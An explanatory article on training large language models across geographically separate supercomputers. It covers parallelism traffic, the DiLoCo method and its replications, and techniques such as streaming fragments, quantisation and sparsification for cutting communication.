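# Low-communication distributed training across geographically separate supercomputers

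## Why does training a large model normally need a single cluster?

Developers normally train a large model on a single cluster, a hall full of processors connected by very fast cables, because the processors have to exchange data at every training step. Low-communication distributed training methods, such as DiLoCo (short for "Distributed Low-Communication"), reduce this to one exchange every few dozen or few hundred steps, so computers in different cities or even different countries can train one model together over much slower connections.

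### What happens in a training step

A language model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are fragments of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. At every position in the text, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training changes the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a high probability.

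Training adjusts the model's weights in steps. In the forward pass, the processors run some text through the model, layer by layer, and compare the predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, they go back through the layers and compute, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. These numbers make up the gradient. An optimiser, a fixed rule for turning gradients into weight changes, then adjusts every weight a little, and the next step begins. The gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as long as the model itself, and its size causes most of the difficulty of training across distant sites.

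The batch is the text that goes into one step. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training with many processors, puts the usual size for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens. A larger batch lets the processors compute for longer between exchanges, but *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a critical batch size that limits the benefit. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps a run needs below that size, while further increases above it save fewer steps and make training less stable.

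Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the pre-trained model on a much smaller, more specialised dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Both phases use the same kind of training step.

No single processor can pre-train a large model. *BOOM*, Ciccone's slides on a project to join public supercomputers, reports about 3,500 tokens a second per GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most AI training) for a model of 14 billion parameters. At that rate, one GPU would need about 100 years to process the 11 trillion tokens in the project's plan. The model also wouldn't fit in one GPU's memory, because training has to store the gradient and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. By Hugging Face's count, all of this takes 16 bytes per weight, or 224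 gigabytes (GB) for this model, and these GPUs have 64 GB each.

Even with enough GPUs, much of their speed goes unused. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the forward and backward passes, excluding any arithmetic repeated to save memory. Ciccone's run reached an MFU of 33% on 400 GPUs. Time that the GPUs spend waiting for data lowers MFU.

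### How GPUs share the work

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting each training step across many GPUs, and these methods differ greatly in what data the GPUs must exchange.

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. The replicas average their gradients before updating, so they all apply the same change to the same weights and stay identical. They exchange gradients once per step, and each gradient is as large as the model.

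Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across a group of GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and does part of every multiplication, and the group has to add up the partial results before any GPU can continue. The GPUs exchange activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. They typically combine them twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass.

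Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One GPU holds the first few layers, the next GPU holds the next few, and so on. Each GPU sends its activations to the next one in the forward pass, and the corresponding gradients return in the backward pass. Traffic is modest because only neighbouring GPUs exchange data, but the later GPUs sit idle until the first activations reach them.

Avesani and colleagues worked out the traffic for a small model of about 128 million weights on eight GPUs, taking each kind of parallelism separately:

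| Kind of parallelism | What the GPUs send | Size of one exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the gradient | 256 MB | once per step |
| Pipeline | activations, and their gradients on the way back | 50 MB | once in each direction at every cut, for each 32,768 tokens |
| Tensor | activations | 50 MB | every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass, every 3 in the backward pass |

How much this slows training depends on whether the GPUs can keep computing during the exchange. With data parallelism they can, as the 2025 Google DeepMind textbook How To Scale Your Model explains in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*. The gradient for a layer is ready as soon as the backward pass has gone through that layer, so the GPUs can send it while they work on the remaining ones. A step then takes about as long as the slower of computing and sending. Tensor parallelism doesn't allow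 this overlap, because the next operation needs the result of the exchange. Hugging Face measured a marked drop in speed when it extended tensor parallelism from 8 GPUs, which fit in one server, to 16, and a steeper one from 16 to 32. Foreman accordingly advises keeping tensor parallelism inside a single server.

The operation that averages the gradients is the all-reduce: it combines a list of numbers from every participant and gives every participant the result. The crude way to do it is for everyone to send everything to everyone else. The usual way for large gradients is a ring. With *p* participants, each divides its gradient into *p* chunks and passes chunks to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes them on, until each participant holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then go round the ring once more. For a gradient of size *M*, each participant sends

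2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

in total. For a large group this approaches twice the gradient, however many participants there are. For two it is exactly *M*: each sends half of its gradient for the other to add up, and then sends back the half that it has finished itself.

### Links inside a node, between nodes and between cities

A supercomputer consists of nodes, which are servers with a handful of GPUs each. The Barcelona machine on which Ciccone's run took place has four Nvidia H100 GPUs per node, according to BSC's specification, *MareNostrum 5*. Inside a node, the GPUs communicate over dedicated connections, which for the H100 carry 900 GB a second per GPU, counting both directions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Between nodes, MareNostrum 5 provides 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second per node, or 25 GB a second for each GPU. This is an ordinary figure, as *Terabyte-Scale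 Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) gives a range of 6.25 to 50 GB a second for a GPU's network link, compared with 300 to 450 GB a second inside the machine.

Between cities the drop is far larger, because a whole site (one supercomputer or data centre in a joint run) shares one connection. If 400 GPUs share a line of 100 gigabits a second, each has about 0.03 GB a second, some 800 times less than it has between nodes in Barcelona. Better lines do exist, and companies with their own fibre have run ordinary data parallelism over long distances. Europe's public machines may get them too. GÉANT's *EuroHPC HyperConnectivity* describes a contract worth up to €60 million over 48 months to connect them at terabits per second, and GÉANT's *Community News HPC* (2025) gave 2026 as the year for the first services. (GÉANT runs the network that connects Europe's research institutions.)

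Distance also adds delay. Light in glass fibre needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes, so a message takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Inside a rack of servers the delay per hop is under one microsecond. No amount of money for better cables removes this gap, but for data parallelism it turns out to matter little. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) gives the time for a ring all-reduce as

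2(*n* − 1) × α + 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *s* × β

where *n* is the number of participants, α the delay per round, *s* the size of the gradient in bytes and β the time to send one byte. Two sites 1,000 km apart pay the delay twice, which makes 10 milliseconds. The rest is bandwidth.

### An example with two sites

Suppose two sites train one model of 14 billion parameters by ordinary data parallelism. Each has 400 GPUs and matches the speed of Ciccone's run, processing 13 million tokens per step at 1.4 million tokens a second, so each step takes about 9.4 seconds of computing. The joint batch is 26 million tokens, which is still within the usual range. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradient is 28 GB, and by the ring formula each site has to send 28 GB (224 gigabits) and receive as much at every step. This takes about 22 seconds on a line of 10 gigabits a second and about 2.2 seconds on a line of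 100 gigabits a second, if the sites have the line to themselves and it always runs at its full rated speed.

| | Sending | Step without overlap | Step with full overlap | Tokens per second, without and with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site alone | none | 9.4 s | 9.4 s | 1.4 million |
| Two sites, 10 gigabits a second | 22.4 s | 31.8 s | 22.4 s | 0.8 and 1.2 million |
| Two sites, 100 gigabits a second | 2.2 s | 11.6 s | 9.4 s | 2.3 and 2.8 million |

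On the slower line, the two sites together process fewer tokens per second than either would alone, even if communication overlaps perfectly with computation. Without overlap, MFU falls from 33% to about 10%. On the faster line, the sites lose a fifth of their speed without overlap and none with it.

Full overlap is a best case, because there is no gradient to send during the forward pass, which takes roughly the first third of the step. On the slower line, a step would therefore last about 25 seconds. On the faster line, the 2.2 seconds of sending fits into the backward pass, except for a small remainder for the layers whose gradients are computed last.

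The same averaging takes very little time inside MareNostrum 5. The run there kept ten copies of the model, each spread over ten nodes. Each copy had to send about 50 GB per step, which its ten nodes could do in about a twentieth of a second at their rated speed.

A bigger model would not change the balance between computing time and sending time. Five times as many weights mean a gradient five times as long, but also about five times as much arithmetic for each token. More computing power at each site would change the balance. With 4,000 GPUs per site and the same batch, computing would take about one second while sending still took 2.2, so even the faster line would be too slow to keep the GPUs busy. A larger batch would help, until it reached the critical size.

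The other kinds of parallelism would send much more data over the same line. LLaMA-2 13B, a model of similar size with 40 layers, has activations of 5,120 numbers per token, according to How To Scale Your Model. For a batch of 13 million tokens, at 2 bytes per number, one full set of activations is about 134 GB. A pipeline split once between the sites would send that much in each direction at every step, nearly five times the size of the gradient. Tensor parallelism across the sites would need 160 exchanges of this size per step, about 21 terabytes in all, which would keep a line of 100 gigabits a second busy for half an hour. So the natural choice is to use tensor and pipeline parallelism inside each site and data parallelism between sites.

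### Why join sites at all

Given these figures, anyone who can get a large enough single cluster should probably use it. For companies, the main obstacle to getting one is electricity. Epoch AI cites projections of training clusters that draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, but the largest spare capacity it found at any one gas power plant in the United States was about 0.8 gigawatts. Requests to connect more than 0.2 gigawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and large campuses also need permits, transmission lines and a utility willing to risk relying on a single customer. Epoch AI still expects companies to build single sites as large as they can, and to spread a training run over several sites only when they run out of better options.

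Academic groups reach the limits of a single cluster much sooner. Ciccone's project had a grant of 250,000 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, to use within three months. The machine has 4,480 H100s, but one job could use at most 400. At that size, the grant would last 26 days, enough to train on about 3 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. Ciccone counts roughly 24,000 GPUs in Germany's JUPITER, 14,000 in Italy's Leonardo and 12,000 in Finland's LUMI, all public machines. A group that won time on several of these could use all of it to train one model if the sites did not have to exchange 28 GB every nine seconds.

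## How does DiLoCo train one model on several machines?

With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the others, and then the sites combine their results into one shared model. In the two-site example, the sites would send the 28 GB over the line about every 15 minutes instead of every nine seconds.

### From phones to data centres

The idea of training separately and averaging occasionally became widely known through work on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes federated averaging, a method for training models on photos and messages that never leave their owners' phones, over connections of 1 MB a second or less. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains it for several steps on its own data and returns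 the new weights, which the server averages to produce the next model. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient at every step.

Averaging two networks' weights might not produce a working network, since the two can solve the same task with quite different weights. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 images. The average was useless when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it did much better on the full set of images than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore gives all participants the same weights at the start of every round, and DiLoCo does too.

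Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, studied the same scheme for ordinary computing clusters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. In local SGD, each worker does this alone for *H* steps, then the workers average their weights. If *H* = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. If *H* is the total number of steps, the workers average only once, at the end. Stich proved that local SGD can use each gradient as well as data parallelism does while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to about the square root of the total number of steps. The proof assumes that the loss is shaped like a simple bowl, which isn't true of language models.

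DiLoCo adapts this method to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) raised *H* to several hundred, whereas most earlier work had used 20 or fewer. They also replaced SGD inside each site with a stronger optimiser and added a second optimiser to combine the replicas.

### One round, step by step

The inner optimiser is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. The outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a sum of past outer gradients, with older ones counting less, and moves the weights in the direction those gradients share.

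A round with *k* sites goes as follows:

1. Every site copies the shared weights *w* into its replica.
2. Every site takes *H* inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data and arrives at its own weights *wᵢ*.
3. Every site subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δ*ᵢ* = *w* − *wᵢ*.
4. The sites average these differences, which gives the outer gradient: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₖ*) / *k*.
5. The outer optimiser updates its momentum *u*, which starts at zero, and then the shared weights:

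*u* ← β × *u* + Δ

*w* ← *w* − α × (β × *u* + Δ)

6. Every site receives the new *w*, and the next round begins.

Here α is the outer learning rate and β the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues settled on 0.7 and 0.9, and later projects have mostly kept similar values. Douillard and colleagues ran the outer step on a central server. If the sites average with an all-reduce instead, each already has Δ and can compute the new weights itself, so step 6 needs no further traffic.

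The outer gradient, Δ, has one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient, and the outer optimiser treats it as one. This is a practical choice with little theory behind it. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that Δ is in general not the gradient of any function.

Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronising these averages across sites, but this tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

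### An example with one weight

Suppose two sites train a model with a single weight. A weight of 4 best fits site A's data, 6 best fits site B's, and 5 best fits the combined data. The shared weight starts at 15, and *H* inner steps move each replica 2% of the way towards its own site's best value.

| Round | Shared weight at the start | Site A arrives at | Site B arrives at | Outer gradient Δ | Momentum *u* | New shared weight |
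|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.000 | 14.780 | 14.820 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 14.734 |
| 2 | 14.734 | 14.519 | 14.559 | 0.195 | 0.375 | 14.362 |
| 3 | 14.362 | 14.154 | 14.194 | 0.187 | 0.524 | 13.900 |

In the first round, site A moves by 0.22 and site B by 0.18, so the outer gradient is 0.20. The shared weight falls by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.266, while plain averaging of the two replicas would have lowered it by 0.20. The outer gradients keep pointing the same way, so the momentum builds up. After ten rounds the shared weight is at 9.4, compared with 13.2 under plain averaging. The momentum also carries the weight too far. It passes 5 in round 19 and falls to about 3.3 before it turns back. Plain averaging would have reached 10.7 by the time of that turn.

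### Why plain averaging does worse

With α = 1 and β = 0, the formulas reduce to plain averaging, which replaces the shared weights with the mean of the replicas (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*). Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly. Adam also performed poorly as the outer optimiser and was unstable, while Nesterov momentum gave the best results. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, also found that Nesterov momentum beat plain averaging for models of 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters.

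One reason is that the average of the replicas' movements is more reliable than any single one. Each replica's movement combines a useful direction with random noise from the text it trained on. The noise differs between sites, so much of it cancels in the average, and the model can then move further in the averaged direction than the replicas did. In the analysis by Khaled and colleagues, which again assumes a bowl-shaped loss, an outer learning rate above 1 can help, and momentum has the same effect as raising that rate. Over many rounds, a momentum coefficient of β multiplies the outer learning rate by 1 / (1 − β), so a rate of 0.7 with momentum of 0.9 acts like a rate of 7. When noise dominates, as it may towards the end of training, smaller outer steps are better.

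Part of DiLoCo's gain comes from its outer step, which also helps when training on a single cluster. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same step to a single replica in one cluster. AdamW alone needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality, and DiLoCo worked best with one replica. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo with one replica beat ordinary training at every model size they tried, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. The experiments below compare DiLoCo with data parallelism that uses AdamW alone, so the benefit of the outer step may hide some of the harm done by infrequent communication.

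Using several workers harms training somewhat. In *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, Agarwala (2026) showed that several workers generate more noise than one in a simplified relative of DiLoCo applied to linear regression, although well-chosen settings can reduce the noise.

### Why replicas drift apart

The replicas are identical at the start of a round, but they train on different text, so their first gradients already differ a little. After the first step they also compute their gradients at different weights, which can separate them further. Stich put a limit on this: the average squared distance between the replicas and their mean is at most

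4 × η² × *G*² × *H*²

where η is the inner learning rate and *G* a bound on the size of the gradient. One inner step moves a replica by roughly η × *G* at most, so *H* steps can move it by *H* times as much. The possible distance between replicas therefore grows in proportion to *H*. The real distance can be much smaller, because replicas that all move the same way stay together. *AutoLoCo* (2026) accordingly measures two things separately: how far the replicas have moved from the shared weights and how well their movements agree.

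In the one-weight example, drift with a very large *H* would take site A to 4 and site B to 6. Their average, 5, is the best joint weight only because errors count equally at both sites. If errors on site A's data counted three times as much, the best joint weight would be 4.5, but the sites would still average to 5. Data parallelism would find 4.5 because site A's larger gradients would have more influence at every step.

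AdamW adds a second problem, which appears even with *H* = 1. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that scaling each site's gradient and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first and then scaling. At the first step, AdamW moves every weight by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. If one site computes a gradient of 3 for some weight and the other computes −1, their moves cancel when averaged. In data parallelism, the weight would make a full move because the average gradient is 1.

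Recent measurements give an idea of the size of the effect. They use the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports the following for eight replicas of a model with 178 million parameters, tuned separately for each *H*:

| Inner steps *H* | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
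| Loss | 2.950 | 2.957 | 2.976 | 3.008 |

Communicating eight times less often thus raises the loss by 0.058, which is a 6% increase in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is roughly the number of tokens the model spreads its probability over.

Communicating very often can also raise the loss. With four replicas of a 134-million-parameter model, *LACCO* (2026) reports a loss of 3.034 at *H* = 5, about 2.96 between 10 and 30, and 3.016 at 75. The other settings were the same for every *H*, so tuning them for each value might reduce these differences. Charles and colleagues did tune the outer learning rate for each *H*, and *H* = 1 was still the worst value they tried. Above *H* = 1, the loss rose with *H*, but less steeply for larger models, which is encouraging for training large models over slow connections.

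### The two-site example with DiLoCo

The two sites had 400 GPUs each and trained a model of 14 billion parameters, with each inner step taking 9.4 seconds. With *H* = 100, each site computes for 940 seconds, or nearly 16 minutes, before exchanging anything. Each site then sends the same 28 GB as before. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the exchange takes up 2.3% of the total time, even if all GPUs sit idle during it.

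| Two sites, 10 gigabits a second, no overlap | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing between exchanges | 9.4 s | 940 s |
| One exchange | 22.4 s | 22.4 s |
| Share of time spent on exchanges | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tokens per second | 0.8 million | 2.7 million |

The two sites would process the planned 11 trillion tokens in about 47 days, while one site alone would need 91. The slower line is enough for this model and these sites, because a line of 100 gigabits a second would cut the share of time spent on exchanges to 0.2% but hardly change the total time.

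DiLoCo saves time only if the model learns as much from each token as it would in a single cluster, which has to be tested experimentally.

### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of text from the web. In the main experiment, they first trained a 150-million-parameter model without DiLoCo for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued from there for 64,000 inner steps each, with an outer step every 500 inner steps, so they communicated 128 times.

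The DiLoCo experiments also deliberately split the training text unevenly between workers. An existing model sorted the text into groups of similar documents, and each worker trained on only one group. In a separate test with the text spread at random, the final perplexity was 15.08, almost the same as the 15.02 with the uneven split.

| How training continued after step 24,000 | Computation | Exchange between workers | Training time | Perplexity |
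|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | none | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, data parallelism | 8× | every step | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | every 500 steps | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | none | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with the same amount of computation and 500 times less communication. However, the last row shows that the same computation could have produced a better model if training had been allowed to take longer. In both eight-worker runs, each step of the shared model uses eight times as much text, and there are fewer steps. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo saves time but uses computation and data less efficiently.

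In other tests, raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Going from 8 workers to 64 lowered it from 15.02 to 14.96, a tiny improvement for eight times as much computation. Starting from random weights rather than from the 24,000-step model raised perplexity by about 0.1. All these tests used models that were small even for 2023, when the leading models were about a thousand times larger.

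### The OpenDiLoCo replication

The company Prime Intellect repeated the main experiment in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) and published the code. It trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers and *H* = 500, this time from random weights. After 88,000 steps, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same computation. The result held up, although DiLoCo only matched data parallelism instead of beating it as before.

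DiLoCo with eight workers also matched data parallelism only at the very end of the run. Had the run stopped at 44,000 steps, the eight workers would have produced a significantly worse model than data parallelism with the same computation, and four workers would have been more efficient. In general, adding workers improved the final model but did not speed up early training the way data parallelism does. A plausible explanation is that more workers mainly reduce noise, while the number of outer steps limits early progress more than noise does. A short joint run between supercomputers may therefore gain little from an extra site.

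The replication also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using four workers and 44,000 steps. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with *H* = 125 and 11.14 with *H* = 500. Jaghouar and colleagues note that each step used four times as much text as before, so *H* = 125 is the fairer comparison with the smaller model.

In the final experiment, four servers in Canada, Finland and two American states, each with eight H100 GPUs, trained the larger model over connections of 0.13 to 0.94 gigabits a second. With *H* = 500, they computed for about 67.5 minutes at a time and then took 300 seconds for the exchange, or 6.9% of the total time. They sent 2 bytes per weight instead of the original 4, with no observed loss of quality, so the 28 GB in the two-site example is a realistic figure.

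### INTELLECT-1

Later in 2024, Prime Intellect used the method to train a much larger model, with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Thirty contributors lent servers in North America, Europe and Asia. Up to 14 servers took part at once, each with eight H100s and its own replica of the model.

They chose a cautious *H* of 100, which meant about 38 minutes of computation between exchanges. The links between servers offered at most 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second, so the servers sent the outer gradient with only 8 bits per weight. The time for an exchange depended heavily on where the servers were:

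| Location of the servers | Typical exchange | Share of time not spent on exchanges | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Without any exchanges, MFU was 43.3%. Even in the worst case, when the servers spent nearly 8 minutes synchronising for every 38 minutes of computation, they kept about five sixths of their speed. Connections between continents were erratic, and some exchanges took twice as long as the typical one.

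INTELLECT-1 provides less evidence about quality, because Prime Intellect did not train the same model in a single cluster for comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 37.5%, against 35.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B, an earlier model trained on the same number of tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 72.3%, against 78.2% for LLaMA-7B. These scores rule out a severe loss of quality, but they cannot show whether DiLoCo made the model a few per cent worse, because the two models differ in size and training data. Charles and colleagues later compared DiLoCo directly with data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, with *H* = 30 and a fifth as many tokens as INTELLECT-1. DiLoCo's loss was 0.2% lower with two replicas and 0.3% higher with four.

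### Every site must hold the whole model

DiLoCo divides the data, but not the model, between sites, so each site needs the full 16 bytes of memory per weight that ordinary training uses, or 224 GB for the 14-billion-parameter model. The outer step also needs the momentum *u* and a copy of the weights from the start of the round, which together add 112 GB at 4 bytes per number. DiLoCo uses these only once per round, so a site can keep them in its servers' ordinary memory rather than on the GPUs, as INTELLECT-1 did.

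The smallest site therefore limits the size of the model, and adding more sites doesn't raise that limit. This restricts a supercomputer much less than a single server, because tensor and pipeline parallelism can spread the replica over many nodes inside the site. At 16 bytes per weight, a model of 400 billion parameters would need 6.4 terabytes, the combined memory of 100 GPUs with 64 GB each. Activations would take up more memory, but a site with 400 such GPUs has 25.6 terabytes. At a site of that size, computing time would limit the training of such a model long before memory did.

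## How can the remaining traffic be reduced and hidden behind computation?

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still carries an outer gradient as large as the model, and the GPUs wait while the sites send it. In the two-site example, the GPUs spend 2.3% of their time waiting with a 10-gigabit-per-second link. That would rise to 19% if the link ran at 1 gigabit per second, or if each site had ten times as many GPUs and finished its inner steps ten times sooner.

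Three quantities matter here. Total traffic is all the data the sites send during a run. Peak traffic is the amount they send in one burst, which largely determines how fast a line they need. Waiting time is the time the GPUs stand idle. The available methods affect them differently:

| Method | Total traffic | Peak traffic | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inner steps between exchanges (larger *H*) | lower | same | lower |
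| Synchronising the model in fragments | same | lower | somewhat lower |
| Training on while the data travels (overlap) | same | same | little or none |
| Fewer bits per number (quantisation) | lower | lower | lower |
| Sending only the largest changes (sparsification) | lower | lower | lower |

### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, added fragments, overlap and quantisation to DiLoCo.

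A fragment is a group of layers, usually three, that the sites synchronise separately from the rest. Every fragment goes through *H* inner steps between two outer steps, but different fragments synchronise at different times. With *H* = 100 and two fragments, the sites synchronise one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. All layers keep training throughout. FedPart, which other researchers developed at the same time, freezes all layers except those due to synchronise next. When Douillard and colleagues tried freezing layers this way, the loss rose from 2.67 to 3.21.

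To overlap communication with computation, each site sends a fragment's outer gradient and keeps training for τ inner steps while it travels. When the averaged gradient arrives, the site applies the outer step to the fragment's last shared weights. The result leaves out the τ steps the site has just taken, so the site moves its fragment only part of the way there, for instance to the midpoint between its current weights and the new shared ones. This delay in applying the shared update raised the loss by less than 0.2% for τ up to 10. Douillard and colleagues advise against a τ above 5, because longer overlap saves hardly any more time.

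For quantisation they used 4 bits per number, one for the sign and three for an exponent, which rounds every number to plus or minus a power of two. The receiving site adds the numbers up at 32 bits. They saw no loss of quality in any experiment. Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, also found 4 bits harmless, with eight replicas of a 416-million-parameter model. They warn that in a ring all-reduce, each participant would have to round again after every addition, and the errors would accumulate. It is better to send chunks directly to whichever participant adds them up, so that rounding happens only twice. Two sites can send each other their whole outer gradients, which takes no more data than a ring would.

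The bandwidth that two sites need follows from the number of weights *N*, the bits per weight *b* and the time per inner step *t*. Averaged over the run, each site sends

average bandwidth = *N* × *b* / (*H* × *t*)

If a fragment has ℓ of the model's *L* layers, all equally large, and its exchange has to finish within τ inner steps, the site needs

peak bandwidth = (ℓ / *L*) × *N* × *b* / (τ × *t*)

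Smaller fragments and longer overlap reduce the peak bandwidth until it equals the average and the link is in constant use. Only a larger *H*, fewer bits per value or slower computation at a site can reduce the average.

Douillard and colleagues simulated what line speed would keep the processors computing 95% of the time, with *H* = 100 and three-layer fragments:

| Gigabits a second needed | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
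|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| with fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| with fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| with fragments, overlap and 4 bits | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With all three changes, larger models need less bandwidth between sites, because the time per step grows faster than the size of a three-layer fragment. Models that use only some of their weights for each token are harder to train this way, because the sites must exchange all the weights but compute with few of them. Even so, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses about 35 billion at a time, needs only 4 gigabits a second in the simulation, compared with 1,000 for data parallelism.

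The simulation ignores the networks inside the sites, but real runs also lose recoverable time to waiting. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a good streaming schedule could have completely hidden INTELLECT-1's roughly 7-minute exchanges behind computation, even on connections five times slower.

Douillard and colleagues also trained a real model with 1 billion parameters and *H* = 100, and compared the loss with that of data parallelism:

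| Training tokens | Data parallelism | Streaming DiLoCo, two replicas | Streaming DiLoCo, four replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 |

In the longest training run, two replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418 with no loss of quality. Four replicas did slightly worse, partly because they used twice the batch size and so took half as many steps. Adding replicas therefore seems to reduce quality more than compression does.

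### Sending only the largest changes

Sparsification saves more data than quantisation by leaving most numbers out. In the usual version, top-*k*, a site sends only the *k* largest entries of its outer gradient and treats the rest as zero. Douillard and colleagues tried this with DiLoCo and found it clearly worse than sending every number at 4 bits.

Error feedback limits the damage. Each site keeps a buffer *e* of everything it has not yet sent, and in each round it does the following:

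1. It adds the new outer gradient to the buffer: *e* ← β × *e* + Δ*ᵢ*.
2. It sends the largest entries of *e*, rounded to a few bits.
3. It subtracts what it sent from *e* and keeps the remainder for later rounds.

Suppose a site may send one number out of three, and β = 1. If its first outer gradient is (5, 3, 1), it sends the 5 and keeps (0, 3, 1) in its buffer. If the next outer gradient is (2, 2, 1), the buffer becomes (2, 5, 2), and the site sends the second number. Small but steady changes are therefore delayed rather than lost.

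The site also has to send each number's position, which can take more data than the number itself. SparseLoCo, a method described below, therefore divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, so that a position takes 12 bits. Sending 64 numbers of 2 bits each from a block takes 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits, or 0.22 bits per weight. That is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits, and 18 times less than sending every number at 4 bits.

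Sending only selected numbers saves less as more sites join. Sites select different positions, so each site usually has to download every other site's selection instead of a single sum. With 20 sites, each receives about 4.2 bits per weight, compared with 7.6 for an efficient exchange of all the numbers at 4 bits each.

### DeMo and Consilience 40B

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), short for Decoupled Momentum, applies sparsification to ordinary data parallelism, where workers exchange data at every step. Each worker keeps its own momentum, the running sum of its gradients. It splits the momentum into blocks and converts each block into a sum of waves with the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression. The worker sends only the strongest waves and subtracts them from its momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error-feedback buffer. Without the subtraction,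 workers kept sending the same few waves and training suffered.

When training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, DeMo sent 55 MB per step instead of 2,417 MB and scored slightly higher than AdamW on three benchmarks. However, the AdamW run used recommended settings, which Peng and colleagues lacked the resources to tune fully. In a later comparison at 512 million parameters, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher loss for DeMo than for AdamW (2.83 versus 2.69). DeMo also sends more data in total than DiLoCo, which would average 24 MB per step for the 1.2-billion-parameter model with *H* = 100.

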